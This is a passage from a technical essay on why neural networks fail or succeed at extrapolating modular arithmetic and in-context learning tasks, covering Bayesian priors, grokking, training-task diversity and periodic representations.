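At test time, the adaptation examples contain information about the new modulus, but a learner may be unable to use it if training has ruled out the right answer. We can see how by replacing the network with an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each modulus (its prior) and updates these probabilities as examples arrive.

Suppose the learner gives each modulus from 1 to 20 a probability of 1/20, and every other modulus a probability of 0. It also knows that the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1. After some examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), the probability of modulus m is proportional to

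P(m) exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ mod m)² / 2σ²)

where P(m) is the prior. With σ = 0.1, each extra unit of squared error divides the probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

Now take three examples from modulus 25: 10→10, 22→22 and 30→5. They identify the modulus completely. A remainder of 22 requires a modulus above 22, and since 30 leaves 5, the modulus must divide 25. The learner compares the examples with its own candidates:

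| Modulus | Remainder of 10 | Remainder of 22 | Remainder of 30 | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 145 |
| 13 | 10 | 9 | 4 | 170 |
| 14 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 205 |
| 15 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 250 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 425 |
| 25 (prior 0) | 10 | 22 | 5 | 0 |

All the other moduli up to 20 have errors above 300. The squared error for modulus 12 is 25 lower than for modulus 13, so the learner's odds for 12 over 13 are e¹²⁵⁰ to 1, or about 10⁵⁴³ to 1. It gives modulus 12 a probability of almost 1, although one of the three examples is 120 standard deviations from that modulus's prediction. This happens because the formula only compares the candidates with each other and doesn't measure how well the best one fits.

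More examples would only move the learner to another wrong answer. If they come evenly from the inputs 0 to 99, it eventually settles on modulus 17, whose sawtooth has the smallest average squared distance from the true one. Its mean squared error is then about 87, whereas always answering 12, the average remainder for modulus 25, would give an error of 52. So a learner that uses its examples perfectly, given its prior, does worse than a constant guess, as the LSTMs did in the 20-20 test.

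The problem is that the learner gives modulus 25 a prior probability of exactly 0, which no evidence can raise. If the prior had been one in a million, the same three examples would have raised the odds in favour of modulus 25 to more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ to 1.

This ideal learner has the lowest possible average squared error on the training tasks if it answers with the average of its candidates' remainders, weighted by their probabilities. More meta-training on moduli 1 to 20 therefore rewards a network for getting closer to the ideal learner, as far as one gradient step allows. That objective doesn't reward the network for remaining able to learn modulus 25.

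But a real network needn't make the same mistakes as the ideal learner. Examples like 22→22 practically never occur in training on moduli 1 to 20, so the training error hardly depends on how the network responds to them. The LSTM that produced curves like those of training moduli behaved much like the Bayesian learner. The MLPs and CNNs did somewhat better than a constant guess, which suggests that they only partly matched the Bayesian learner. Some transformers do better than the corresponding Bayesian learner outside their training tasks.

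Aguilar and colleagues saw the same kind of influence in practice with TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on a large collection of time series. When they gave it values from the degree-9 polynomial, it continued them roughly as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. The two curves almost coincide on the range it was given, so its earlier training determined the forecast.

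### When the information is there but training fails

Bencomo and colleagues' claim concerns further optimisation on the old tasks. It doesn't rule out a network learning modulus 25 by training for long enough on plenty of examples from it, because that modulus would then no longer be missing from its data. Even in the 20-20 test, networks that started from random weights and received all hundred examples had lower errors after ten steps than after one, in all seven combinations of architecture and input.

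Networks can also fail on tasks that their training data cover completely, because gradient descent doesn't find a solution. This can happen with sums of many numbers under a large modulus. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. Both the training and the test examples were random lists of numbers from 0 to 256. With a standard training procedure, only 1.3% of answers were off by at most 1 (within 0.5% of the modulus), which is about what random guessing would achieve.

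Training on data that exactly matched the test distribution failed, but the same architecture reached 99.8% with the same number of examples when Saxena and colleagues changed how they trained it, mainly by including many lists in which some of the numbers were 0. Such lists have fewer terms to add, so their sums wrap around the modulus fewer times. When they tracked a network learning to add 64 numbers, it learned to add lists with few nonzero terms first, then lists with more.

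Saxena and colleagues also found why training can stall. Their networks output a point in the plane, and the right answer is a position on a circle. Until a network can distinguish between the answers, it minimises its average squared error by outputting the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any answer. They added a penalty proportional to r² + 1/r², where r is the output's distance from the centre. The penalty is smallest on the circle (r = 1) and grows without limit as the output approaches the centre. It made no real difference for 16 terms modulo 257, but it helped on harder problems from cryptography.

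*Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* leaves the inputs unchanged but computes some of the sums modulo Kq instead of the target modulus q, where K is a small whole number. With q = 257, sixteen random numbers from 0 to 256 add up to about 2,048 on average, so the sum wraps about eight times. With K = 4, the larger modulus is 1,028, and the sum wraps only about twice. The best K and share of changed answers came from a search over K from 4 to 9 and shares from 10% to 40%.

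The table compares this method with the method of adding zeros:

| Task | Measure | Examples | Auxiliary modulus | Added zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 terms, modulo 257 | Exactly right | 100,000 | 93.0% | 11.8% |
| 16 terms, modulo 257 | Exactly right | 1 million | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| 128 terms, modulo 974,269 | Within 5% of the modulus | 1 million | 97.0% | 9.5% |
| 128 terms, modulo 974,269 | Within 5% of the modulus | 10 million | 100.0% | 93.9% |

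Random guessing would score 10% on the larger task, so the method of adding zeros had learned nothing from a million examples. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives the same percentages in its abstract for 64 terms and a tenth as many examples, but its results table gives them for 128 terms.

Easier optimisation may not explain the whole gain. Changing the answers to modulo Kq also gives the network some information about how many times each sum wrapped around q, which the answers modulo q don't reveal. But the original answers are enough to determine the rule, since the method of adding zeros also succeeds with ten times as many examples.

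The training error helps distinguish the two kinds of failure. Before the new methods, networks that added many terms failed even on fresh examples of the kind they were trained on. The bitstring LSTM in the 20-20 test, by contrast, was already almost perfect on its training moduli, so it had little to gain from fitting them better. The methods for long sums also work with one target modulus at a time, and neither paper tests whether the resulting network can handle a different one.

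### Optimisers have preferences of their own

The best reason to doubt the "blind" view is that an optimiser also influences which solution the model reaches as it lowers the error. When many solutions fit the data equally well, different optimisers end up at different ones.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the target output 5. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its input, so it ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. Another optimiser might move both weights by the same amount at each step, roughly as Adam does at the start of training, and end at w₁ = w₂ = 5/3. Both models fit the example perfectly, but for the new input (2, 1), the first outputs 4 and the second outputs 5.

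Larger networks behave in the same way. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks successively on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights affect one another, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with AdamW or plain gradient descent. The Shampoo networks' internal features also occupied fewer dimensions, even when all the networks started from identical weights. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that in financial forecasting, the optimiser can determine which function a network learns even when the test errors are statistically indistinguishable. According to *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026), the learning rate, batch size and momentum also influence which solution training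 reaches.

In modular arithmetic, a network can learn the general rule long after it has memorised its training pairs, which is called grokking. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a network with one hidden layer on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97. After about a million steps, it had memorised all the training pairs, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs was still close to chance. After about ten times as many steps, that accuracy jumped to 100%. The network already fitted the training pairs perfectly by memorising them, so the training answers alone can't explain why it went on to learn the general rule.

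Lyu and colleagues attribute the jump to weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They proved that, for a broad class of networks that start with large weights, training has two phases. If the starting weights are α times their ordinary size, the change comes at about

t ≈ (ln α)/λ

where t measures training time. Until then, the weights shrink in proportion to e^(−λt) but keep almost the same direction, and the network behaves like a method with a fixed similarity function. At time (ln α)/λ, the weights have shrunk to ordinary size. The network then leaves this phase and moves towards a solution that fits the data with the smallest possible weights. For modular addition, that solution evidently follows the general rule. In their experiments, weaker weight decay delayed the jump,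 as the formula predicts. Without any weight decay, the network still learned the rule in the end, but gradually, so gradient descent must have some preference for it even without the penalty.

This contradicts the strongest version of the claim. Optimisation can favour a general rule when the data don't require one. Hasson and colleagues also wrote that even if a network contains a simple rule, it doesn't "use" that rule to extrapolate. Nanda and colleagues later found a network whose answers for new pairs depended on such a rule, but those pairs were under the same modulus as the training data, so the result doesn't show that the network would extrapolate to another modulus.

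The bias towards small weights is also an inductive bias, and it can be the wrong one for a task. Lyu and colleagues constructed a classification task that produces the reverse of grokking, which they call "misgrokking". The network first reaches perfect accuracy on both training and test examples. With further training, it moves to a solution with smaller weights, and its test accuracy suddenly drops. When the correct rule depended on only three of the input features, the same kind of network showed ordinary grokking. So longer training helps or hurts depending on whether the solution with small weights is the correct one.

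Bencomo and colleagues can accept this because they count the training algorithm as a source of inductive bias. By their definition, a preference for small weights is structure from outside the data. Their meta-training included this preference by using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.01, but the networks still failed above modulus 20.

They may have stopped too early for grokking, however, because they trained each network until it converged. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the jump came long after the network had fitted its training data. Longer training would help with new moduli only if a procedure that works for every modulus needs smaller weights than one that works only up to 20. That seems likely if the alternative is to store a thousand separate sawtooth curves, but less likely if it is to store twenty. One could test whether longer training helps by continuing meta-training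 for ten or a hundred times as long, at several strengths of weight decay, and recording the error on moduli 21 to 40 throughout.

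## Does a wider range of training tasks remove the failure?

Training on a wider range of tasks removes the failure for some families of tasks. Transformers trained on a large enough part of a family of linear functions can succeed on the whole family, including the functions least like those in training. But that family is bounded, whereas moduli can be arbitrarily large. In the closest experiment on an unbounded family, a wider training range only moved the point of failure further out.

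### Learning a whole sphere from part of it

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to infer linear functions in context. Each function multiplies ten inputs by ten weights and adds the results:

y = w · x

Each task w is a point on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, because the squares of its weights add up to 1. The training tasks came from a cap, which contains every point within a chosen angle of a fixed pole. A 90° cap is half the sphere, and a 180° cap is all of it. Goddard and colleagues trained twelve models, on caps from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each one in narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole.

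Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° did well inside the cap and badly outside it. For caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low everywhere and hardly depended on the angle. Adding noise with a variance of 0.25 to the answers raised this threshold to about 135°.

This is extrapolation by the convex-hull definition, because the hull of a 120° cap is a solid ball with a slice missing on the far side, and the opposite pole is in that slice. The slice is small in ten dimensions, where a 120° cap covers 94% of the sphere's surface. But its size can't fully explain the threshold, which was still near 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap covers only 75%. Models with two, three and ten layers also had about the same threshold. Goddard and colleagues found thresholds for a classification task (135°) and for the functions that a small ReLU network can compute (60° or 135°, depending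 on how they chose its weights) as well. They don't explain why the thresholds lie where they do.

### Better than the ideal learner

An ideal Bayesian learner for the same training tasks would fail outside the cap. It gives every task there a prior probability of 0, like the learner in the last section that could not recognise modulus 25. The best it can do is choose the nearest task inside the cap. Suppose the true task is the opposite pole. The nearest point in a 120° cap is 60° away, and using those weights, w′, gives a mean squared error of

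|w − w′|² = 2 − 2 cos 60° = 1

Always answering 0 would give the same error. The transformers trained on wide caps had errors close to 0. Goddard and colleagues began to see some success on the far side with caps of 45°, but full success required wider caps.

The transformers' success outside the cap counts against a strict reading of Bencomo and colleagues' claim that optimisation distils only structure present in the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues attribute it to the transformers' failure to match the Bayesian learner. The Bayesian learner has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so the training objective does not reward success outside the cap, and the architecture or the optimiser must have favoured a more general method.

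Training on a wider range of tasks may still lead a model to learn a more general method. Every training task is a linear function of the same ten inputs, and ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting such functions, assumes only that. It recovers any w from ten noiseless examples. Models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, although their error didn't fall to exactly 0 after ten examples. Models trained on narrow caps beat least squares when they had only a few examples, because training had already narrowed down where w could be. That advantage shrinks as the cap widens, which may be why models trained on wide caps behave more like least squares.

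Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of which new tasks a model can handle. Suppose some training tasks use only the first five inputs and the others use only the next five. For a simplified transformer with linear attention, they prove that the best weights for those tasks also work for tasks that combine all ten inputs, given long enough prompts. The same holds for any task in the span of the training tasks, which is the set of all their weighted sums. If the test tasks tilt out of the span by an angle θ, the mean squared error becomes

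q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the dimension of the span and σ² is the variance of the noise. With q = 10 and no noise, the error is 2.5 at 30° and 10 at 90°, where the model does no better than answering 0. A small GPT-2 model behaved in the same way.

The theorem doesn't explain the threshold at 120°, since even a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions, but it does suggest a measurement for moduli. The new sawtooths in both remainder tests lie outside the span of the training ones, and the formula depends on how far outside they are. The sawtooth for modulus 30 contains a wave that repeats every 30 numbers, which is slower than any wave in the sawtooths for moduli up to 20. The corresponding wave for modulus 20 falls between those for moduli 19 and 21. The angles between the new sawtooths and the training span are therefore probably larger in the 20-20 test, and one could calculate them directly. They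 would be only a rough guide, because the networks in that experiment don't use linear attention.

### The number of tasks and their spread

In those first experiments, Goddard and colleagues drew a new task from the cap for every training sequence. They then limited the number of distinct tasks to between 4 and 2,048. With ten different numbers of tasks, twelve cap angles and four models for each combination, they trained 480 models, which fell into three groups:

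| Training tasks | New tasks from the same cap | Tasks on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Fail | Fail |
| Enough, from a narrow cap | Succeed | Fail |
| Enough, from a wide cap | Succeed | Succeed |

The boundary for success on the far side was diagonal on their chart, so the width needed depended on the number of tasks. Bencomo and colleagues used twenty training moduli in both tests, but spread them over a range twice as wide in Odd-Even as in 20-20.

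He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, found a similar transition in modular arithmetic. Their tasks have the form

z = ax + by mod 29

Each pair (a, b) defines one task, so there are 29² = 841 tasks. The transformer had to infer the task from up to 32 examples of x, y and z. Six-layer models began to solve unseen tasks when they trained on about 256 tasks, or 30% of the total, and their accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same point. He and colleagues interpret this as a switch from picking a memorised task to computing the answer from the examples.

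They also worked out how the models compute the answer. Suppose the examples show that (1, 0) gives 5 and (0, 1) gives 7. The pair (3, 4) is three times the first plus four times the second, so its answer is 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 29. Four-layer models learned to combine examples in this way. Two-layer models mostly used a simpler method that works only if the new pair is a multiple of an earlier one. For example, if (2, 3) gives 2, then (4, 6) gives 4.

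Having enough tasks didn't guarantee success. With 256 training tasks, the six-layer model's accuracy on new tasks rose and then declined as training continued, probably because the model came to rely on memorisation. The makeup of each training batch also mattered. Models trained on randomly drawn batches learned no tasks, so He and colleagues included every task equally often in each batch.

Each model saw only one modulus, though. Every task required multiplication and addition modulo 29, so a model could learn those operations from the training tasks and reuse them for any new a and b. There are also no tasks with larger a or b to test, since both only run from 0 to 28. Tao and colleagues did vary the modulus, and they recommend that the number of training moduli be at least a quarter of the test modulus. However, their test moduli lay within the training range.

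### Picking a known task or inferring a new one

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) found both methods in a single network. In one experiment, a transformer predicts the rolls of a biased die. If the die appeared in training, the transformer can identify it and use its probabilities. If the die is new, counting past rolls works better. For example, if 40 of the first 100 rolls were sixes, the chance of another six is about 40%. Yan and colleagues call the first method Bayesian task retrieval and the second extrapolative task learning.

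They trained on three common dice, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rarer dice, which shared the other 10%. For the common dice, the network's internal activity contained a mixture of three fixed patterns, called task vectors, one for each die. The proportions of the mixture closely tracked the Bayesian probabilities of the three dice. When training included many rare dice, sequences from new dice produced activity almost at right angles to these patterns. Yan and colleagues then removed each component in turn and measured how much of the benefit of seeing earlier rolls was lost:

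| Component removed | Benefit lost on common dice | Benefit lost on new dice |
|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Component for new dice | 4% | 96% |

A loss above 100% means the network's predictions were worse than before it saw any rolls. Experiments with linear regression and with sequences where each symbol depends on the previous one gave similar results.

A network with a second method of this kind could beat the Bayesian learner on new tasks while still retrieving the old ones. Yan and colleagues also tested why variety encourages the second method. Adding rare dice had reduced the training data for each one, and when they kept the data per die constant, the shift towards counting disappeared over the range they could test. Variety may therefore help by making individual tasks harder to memorise, but twenty moduli are easy to memorise when each has plenty of training data.

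For remainders, the equivalent of counting would be estimating the modulus from the examples, for instance from the largest remainder so far. Tao and colleagues found an attention head that does something similar. A die's observed frequencies are already the prediction, but a network still has to turn an estimated modulus into a whole sawtooth. If its later layers can do that only for moduli up to 20, a correct estimate of 30 won't help. The dice don't test this problem, because a new die's probabilities lie between 0 and 1, like those of all the others. Yan and colleagues also say they can't yet explain how the second method works inside the network.

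### Tasks without an upper limit

On a sphere, a task outside a 120° training cap is at most 60° from the cap's edge. All the tasks also produce answers of the same typical size, so a test at the opposite pole involves no unusually large numbers. Moduli, by contrast, have no upper limit, so nearly all of them lie far beyond the training range, whether it ends at 20 or 20,000. Larger moduli also leave larger remainders.

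Goddard and colleagues also tested their models on spheres of other radii, multiplying all the weights by the same factor. Models trained on caps of at least 45° succeeded on smaller spheres, although every training task had a radius of 1. The researchers report no such success on larger spheres, and other experiments suggest that larger weights are much harder.

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on functions of the form a + bx, with a, b and x all between −1 and 1. There was no noise, so two examples were enough to determine a and b, and the prompts contained up to about 40. At test time, they widened the range of a and b but not of x. They also trained models on wider ranges of all three. The table gives mean squared errors:

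| Training range of a, b and x | Test on ±1 | Test on ±2 | Test on ±5 | Test on ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| ±5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| ±10 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| ±100 | 2,218 | 2,374 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

Least squares would be exact in every column. The raw errors are hard to compare because larger a and b also mean larger answers. Always answering 0 would give an error of about 1.8 on ±2 and 44 on ±10. At twice its training range, the ±1 model's error was about 2% of that baseline, and the ±5 model's was about 4%. So a training range five times wider moved the failure roughly five times farther out. This pattern comes from only two models, and the wider range of x in training may have affected it.

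Larger answers alone can't account for the ±5 model's errors. The answers in its training could be as large as 5 + 5 × 5 = 30, but those in the ±10 test never exceeded 20. The failure also wasn't due only to the final normalisation layer, which limits the size of the output. Naim and colleagues trained another ±1 model without that layer, and its error on ±10 was 36.

The ±100 model failed even within its own training range. Naim and colleagues don't count this failure as evidence about extrapolation, because the model's training answers could exceed 10,000 and they used the same training procedure as before. But the failure shows that widening the range can make the training tasks themselves too hard to learn. Starting with some easier tasks may help. Tao and Barkeshli found that training on modulus 2¹⁸ worked best when 1% of the early sequences had the smaller modulus 2¹⁶.

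Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, found an even larger effect of scale. They trained a transformer to solve systems of linear equations, then made the target values ten times larger. Its mean squared error rose by a factor of 10⁸. If its relative accuracy had stayed constant, the error would have risen by a factor of only 100. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept about the same precision.

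### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could test whether moduli behave like tasks on a sphere or like larger weights by widening the range of training moduli and measuring how far above it the networks succeed. The inputs would have to go beyond 99, because every modulus from 100 up leaves inputs from 0 to 99 unchanged, so a network trained on moduli 1 to 80 would have few new functions left to learn. Inputs from 0 to 2,047, which fit into eleven bits, would include at least five full cycles for every modulus up to 400.

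Researchers could train separate networks on moduli up to 20, 40, 80 and 160, then test each on all the larger moduli up to 400. To stop large moduli from dominating, they could divide each error by (m² − 1)/12, the approximate error of the best constant guess. A network's reach would be the last modulus before this ratio first exceeds, say, 10%. The table shows how the reach might grow, with invented numbers:

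| Largest training modulus | Reach if the distance is constant | Reach if the ratio is constant | Reach if there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 85 | 100 | 400 |
| 160 | 165 | 200 | 400 |

If the distance stayed constant, the networks would handle only the nearest new moduli, however wide their training. A constant ratio would match the pattern in Naim and colleagues' results. Wider training would help, but the networks would always fail at some larger modulus. A threshold would resemble Goddard and colleagues' result and would be the best evidence that varied training can produce a general method. Researchers would still need to test larger inputs to check that the success continued beyond 400.

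Widening the range from 20 to 160 also raises the number of training moduli from 20 to 160. To separate the two effects, a second set of networks should train on only 20 moduli spread over each range. All the networks must also reach a low error on their own training moduli, or the experiment could repeat the failure of the ±100 model. Researchers should run the experiment with both in-context learning and one-step adaptation, because the thresholds come from transformers that infer tasks in context, whereas Bencomo and colleagues' networks had to adapt in a single gradient step.

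## What has to be built into a network for it to extrapolate?

For remainders, a change of coordinates is enough to turn the failed extrapolation into interpolation. Every remainder function is the same sawtooth at a different scale, because

x mod m = m × {x/m}

where {x/m} is the fractional part of x/m, the part after the decimal point. To find 77 mod 30, we divide 77 by 30 to get 2.567, keep the 0.567 and multiply it by 30, which gives 17.

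Suppose a network computes x mod m by taking x/m as input instead of x and learning to output the fractional part, which a fixed last step multiplies by m. In the 20-20 test, x runs from 0 to 99, so modulus 20 alone covers values of x/m from 0 to 4.95 in steps of 0.05. For moduli 21 to 40, x/m never exceeds 99/21, or about 4.7, so all the inputs lie inside the training range even though the moduli are outside it. Larger moduli only make x/m smaller. The network's outputs no longer grow with the modulus either, since a fractional part always lies between 0 and 1.

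The drop at the end of each tooth remains hard. For moduli up to 20, the fractional part never exceeds 19/20, or 0.95, so the training data contain no points between there and the next whole number, where it returns to 0. For each modulus m from 21 to 40, only the largest remainder, m − 1, falls into this gap. With modulus 40, for example, 39/40 is 0.975. A network that joined its training points with straight lines would be exact everywhere else, but in the gap its line would fall from 0.95 to 0. After multiplying by m, it would answer 19 for the largest remainder of every new modulus. That is nearly right for modulus 21, where the answer is 20, but far too low for modulus 40, where it is 39.

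This network would have a mean squared error of about 3.3, averaged over moduli 21 to 40. The meta-trained networks that Bencomo and colleagues tested had errors between 52 and 113.

Most of the improvement comes from the person who chose the coordinates. That person knew that all the sawtooths have the same shape and supplied the modulus, which the networks in the original experiment never receive. A network that had to estimate m from its adaptation examples would need to be very accurate. If it estimated 30.1 instead of 30, it would answer 29.8 at x = 90, where the right answer is 0. Aguilar and colleagues gave their network similar help by supplying sin x and cos x instead of x.

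Coordinates can help even if they don't contain the exact period, though less reliably. Powell and colleagues compared their binary encoding with a Fourier encoding, which replaces a number with sines and cosines at frequencies 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With 24 cycles of a wave in the full range, both encodings succeeded on all four wave shapes. With about 22.6 cycles, the Fourier encoding failed on every shape, while the binary encoding still worked on all four. It was least reliable on the triangle wave, with errors from 0.03 to 0.50 over five training runs, on a scale where always predicting the average scores 1. With 17 cycles, both encodings were unreliable. When the network received the plain number, it couldn't fit the waves even within the training range.

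### Sine units and longer sums

A designer can also build periodicity into the network's units. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies networks that add a list of numbers modulo m. The network receives a count of how often each value from 0 to m − 1 occurs in the list, passes these counts through one hidden layer, and scores every possible answer.

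They proved that two sine units are enough for lists of any length. Both units multiply the count of each value r by the angle 2πr/m and add up the results. If the numbers in the list add up to S, both units therefore arrive at the angle 2πS/m. One unit takes the sine of this angle. The other has a bias of π/2, which it adds to the angle before taking the sine, and this gives the cosine. The output layer then combines the two to give each possible answer q the score

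sin(2πq/m) sin(2πS/m) + cos(2πq/m) cos(2πS/m) = cos(2π(S − q)/m)

This is a single-frequency version of the clock method that Nanda and colleagues found in a trained transformer, so the right remainder again gets the highest score. For 5 + 4 + 6 modulo 7, the sum is 15 and each step is about 51.4 degrees. Fifteen steps make two full turns plus about 51.4 degrees, which is the position of 1. A fourth number would move the angle further round, and none of the weights depends on how many numbers there are.

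ReLU networks of the same form, without biases, can't be exact for two list lengths that differ modulo m. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every score by the same number, so the highest score stays the highest. With modulus 97, for example, the count of 1s is 2 for the list 1, 1 and 3 for the list 1, 1, 1. All other counts are 0, so the second input is 1.5 times the first. The network must therefore give both lists the same answer, but the right answers are 2 and 3.

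This proof concerns lists that repeat a single number, which hardly ever occur at random, so it doesn't show how often a ReLU network will be wrong. It also no longer works if the network has biases. Huang and Li proved separately that a ReLU network needs at least (n − m)/(m + 2) units to add n numbers exactly modulo m. For 811 numbers modulo 97, that minimum is only eight units.

Huang and Li trained networks with 1,024 units on lists of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers and tested them on lists of up to 811, with modulus 97 or 53. Once the training set reached about 8,000 examples, the sine networks were perfect on the training lengths and almost perfect on far longer lists. The ReLU networks struggled even on the training lengths and soon fell to chance on longer ones, so their failure on longer lists is not purely a failure to extrapolate. For each length, Huang and Li reported the best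 result from seven strengths of weight decay, so the comparison shows what each kind of network can do under favourable settings. Sine networks with biases depended less on the strength of weight decay.

Long sums require precise angles. With modulus 97, neighbouring answers are 3.7 degrees apart, so the two-unit network would give a wrong answer if its total angle were off by more than about 1.9 degrees. If every weight were too large by 0.01 degrees, the errors would add up to 8 degrees over a list of 811 numbers. The trained networks may reduce this problem by averaging over many units.

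A network with sine units may not use their periodicity. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) describes networks that mix sine units with ReLUs and perform better on noisy sinusoidal signals. The networks did just as well with a truncated sine or tanh, neither of which repeats, in place of the sine. Most inputs to these units lay between about −1.5 and 1.5, where the three curves look alike.

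Belcak and Wattenhofer had similar trouble with "snake" units, which compute x + sin²(ax). When the frequency a was trainable, training often pushed it as high as possible, which let the networks fit the training points without finding the period. In their simplest test, a single snake unit had to learn the output of another snake unit with a = 1. The learner's a started between 0.7 and 1.3, but in most runs it settled at a nearby value other than 1. Huang and Li mention a related danger. A single sine unit can fit any yes-or-no labels on arbitrarily large sets of suitably chosen whole numbers by changing only its frequency, so it can fit noise as easily as a rule.

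The inputs probably explain why Huang and Li's networks avoided these problems. Counts are whole numbers, so a weight that is off by a full turn gives the same result, and each value has its own weight, which training can adjust separately. Belcak and Wattenhofer's networks had to find one frequency for a continuous input, so any error in the frequency matters more the further out the network predicts.

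### Rotations and larger shifts

Jha, Xie and colleagues (*BRo-JEPA*, 2026) built a circle into the step that applies an operation. Their model receives an image of a handwritten digit and a shift such as +3, and must predict the resulting digit modulo 10, so 8 and +3 give 1. They trained the model only on +1 and −1, then tested it on shifts from ±2 to ±9.

An encoder turns the image into 64 numbers, which the model treats as 32 points, each on its own plane. To apply a shift k, the model rotates every point by k times that point's rotation angle. If every angle were 36 degrees, a tenth of a turn, a shift of +7 would rotate every point by 252 degrees, the same as seven rotations by 36 degrees. The model therefore needs no training on +7 as long as each +1 takes the points for one digit to the points for the next.

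The training method encourages this arrangement. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the model learns to predict the features of the target image rather than its label. If R is the rotation for +1 and z₃ stands for the features of a 3, training on +1 pushes the model towards

R z₃ ≈ z₄ and R z₄ ≈ z₅, and therefore R² z₃ ≈ z₅

The last relation is the correct result for +2, which never occurs in training. A separate classifier reads the predicted digit from the features, but its errors don't affect how the encoder learns.

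To find out which parts of the design mattered, Jha and colleagues trained versions without them. The table gives accuracy for versions that use ResNet-18 as the encoder:

| What the model learns to predict | How it applies a shift | Training shifts | New shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit label | Ordinary layers | 97.9% | 1.3% |
| Digit label | Rotations with fixed angles | 99.4% | 53.6% |
| Digit label | Rotations with learned angles | 99.2% | 50.3% |
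| Features of the target image | Ordinary layers | 99.3% | 3.5% |
| Features of the target image | Rotations with fixed angles | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Features of the target image | Rotations with learned angles | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The version that learned its own angles scored highest on new shifts, at 99.44%. With a simpler encoder, the label-trained model without rotations reached 5.2%, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Jha and colleagues found that such a model learns the sign of a new shift but not its size. If it treats every positive shift as +1 and every negative one as −1, it gets all the new shifts wrong.

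Rotations alone raised the score only to about 50%. When a model learns from labels, the rotated features of a 3 have to be classified as 4, but they don't have to match the features of an actual 4, so a second rotation can produce features that are classified as the wrong digit.

The test is also slightly easier than it looks, because two of the sixteen new shifts are equivalent to old ones. Modulo 10, +9 has the same effect as −1, and −9 has the same effect as +1. A model could score 12.5% by getting only those two right, which may be why label-trained models whose points all shared a single angle scored between 13% and 17%. This hardly affects the best result, since the other fourteen shifts must still average at least 99.3%.

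The version that predicted features with ordinary layers was 3.5% accurate when it applied larger shifts directly, but 99.3% accurate when Jha and colleagues made it build them from single steps, such as applying +1 three times instead of +3 once. It had learned a reliable single step but couldn't combine several steps into one. Adding a training penalty for disagreement between one large step and several small ones raised its direct accuracy to 92.9%, but this also introduced the larger shifts into training.

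Jha and colleagues repeated the experiment with handwritten letters, where shifts wrap from z back to a, so the modulus is 26. Their model scored 94.4% on new shifts, while the best label-trained model with rotations scored 25.1%.

### What a new modulus would require

With the modulus fixed, Huang and Li's networks extrapolate to longer sums and Jha and colleagues' model extrapolates to larger shifts, but neither would work with a modulus it hadn't trained on. The angle 2πx/m is x/m of a full turn, so both methods use the coordinates from the start of this section, with m stored in the weights. To switch from modulus 10 to modulus 12, a network that uses a single angle would have to change it from 36 degrees to 30.

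A network could be designed to adapt to a new modulus by changing only this angle, which would be much simpler than learning a new sawtooth. Researchers could train it on moduli 1 to 20 and test it on 21 to 40. But a single gradient step might not find the right angle, since Belcak and Wattenhofer's snake units usually missed the right frequency even after full training.

Belcak and Wattenhofer had more success by searching for the period. They trained populations of small networks, each with its own guess p. Each network received x and x mod p as inputs, and the algorithm generated new guesses from the best-fitting networks. These populations extrapolated better than every other model in their comparison. The same method would work very well for remainders, but only because one of the inputs, x mod p, would be the answer once the search found the right p.

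### Learning how tasks differ

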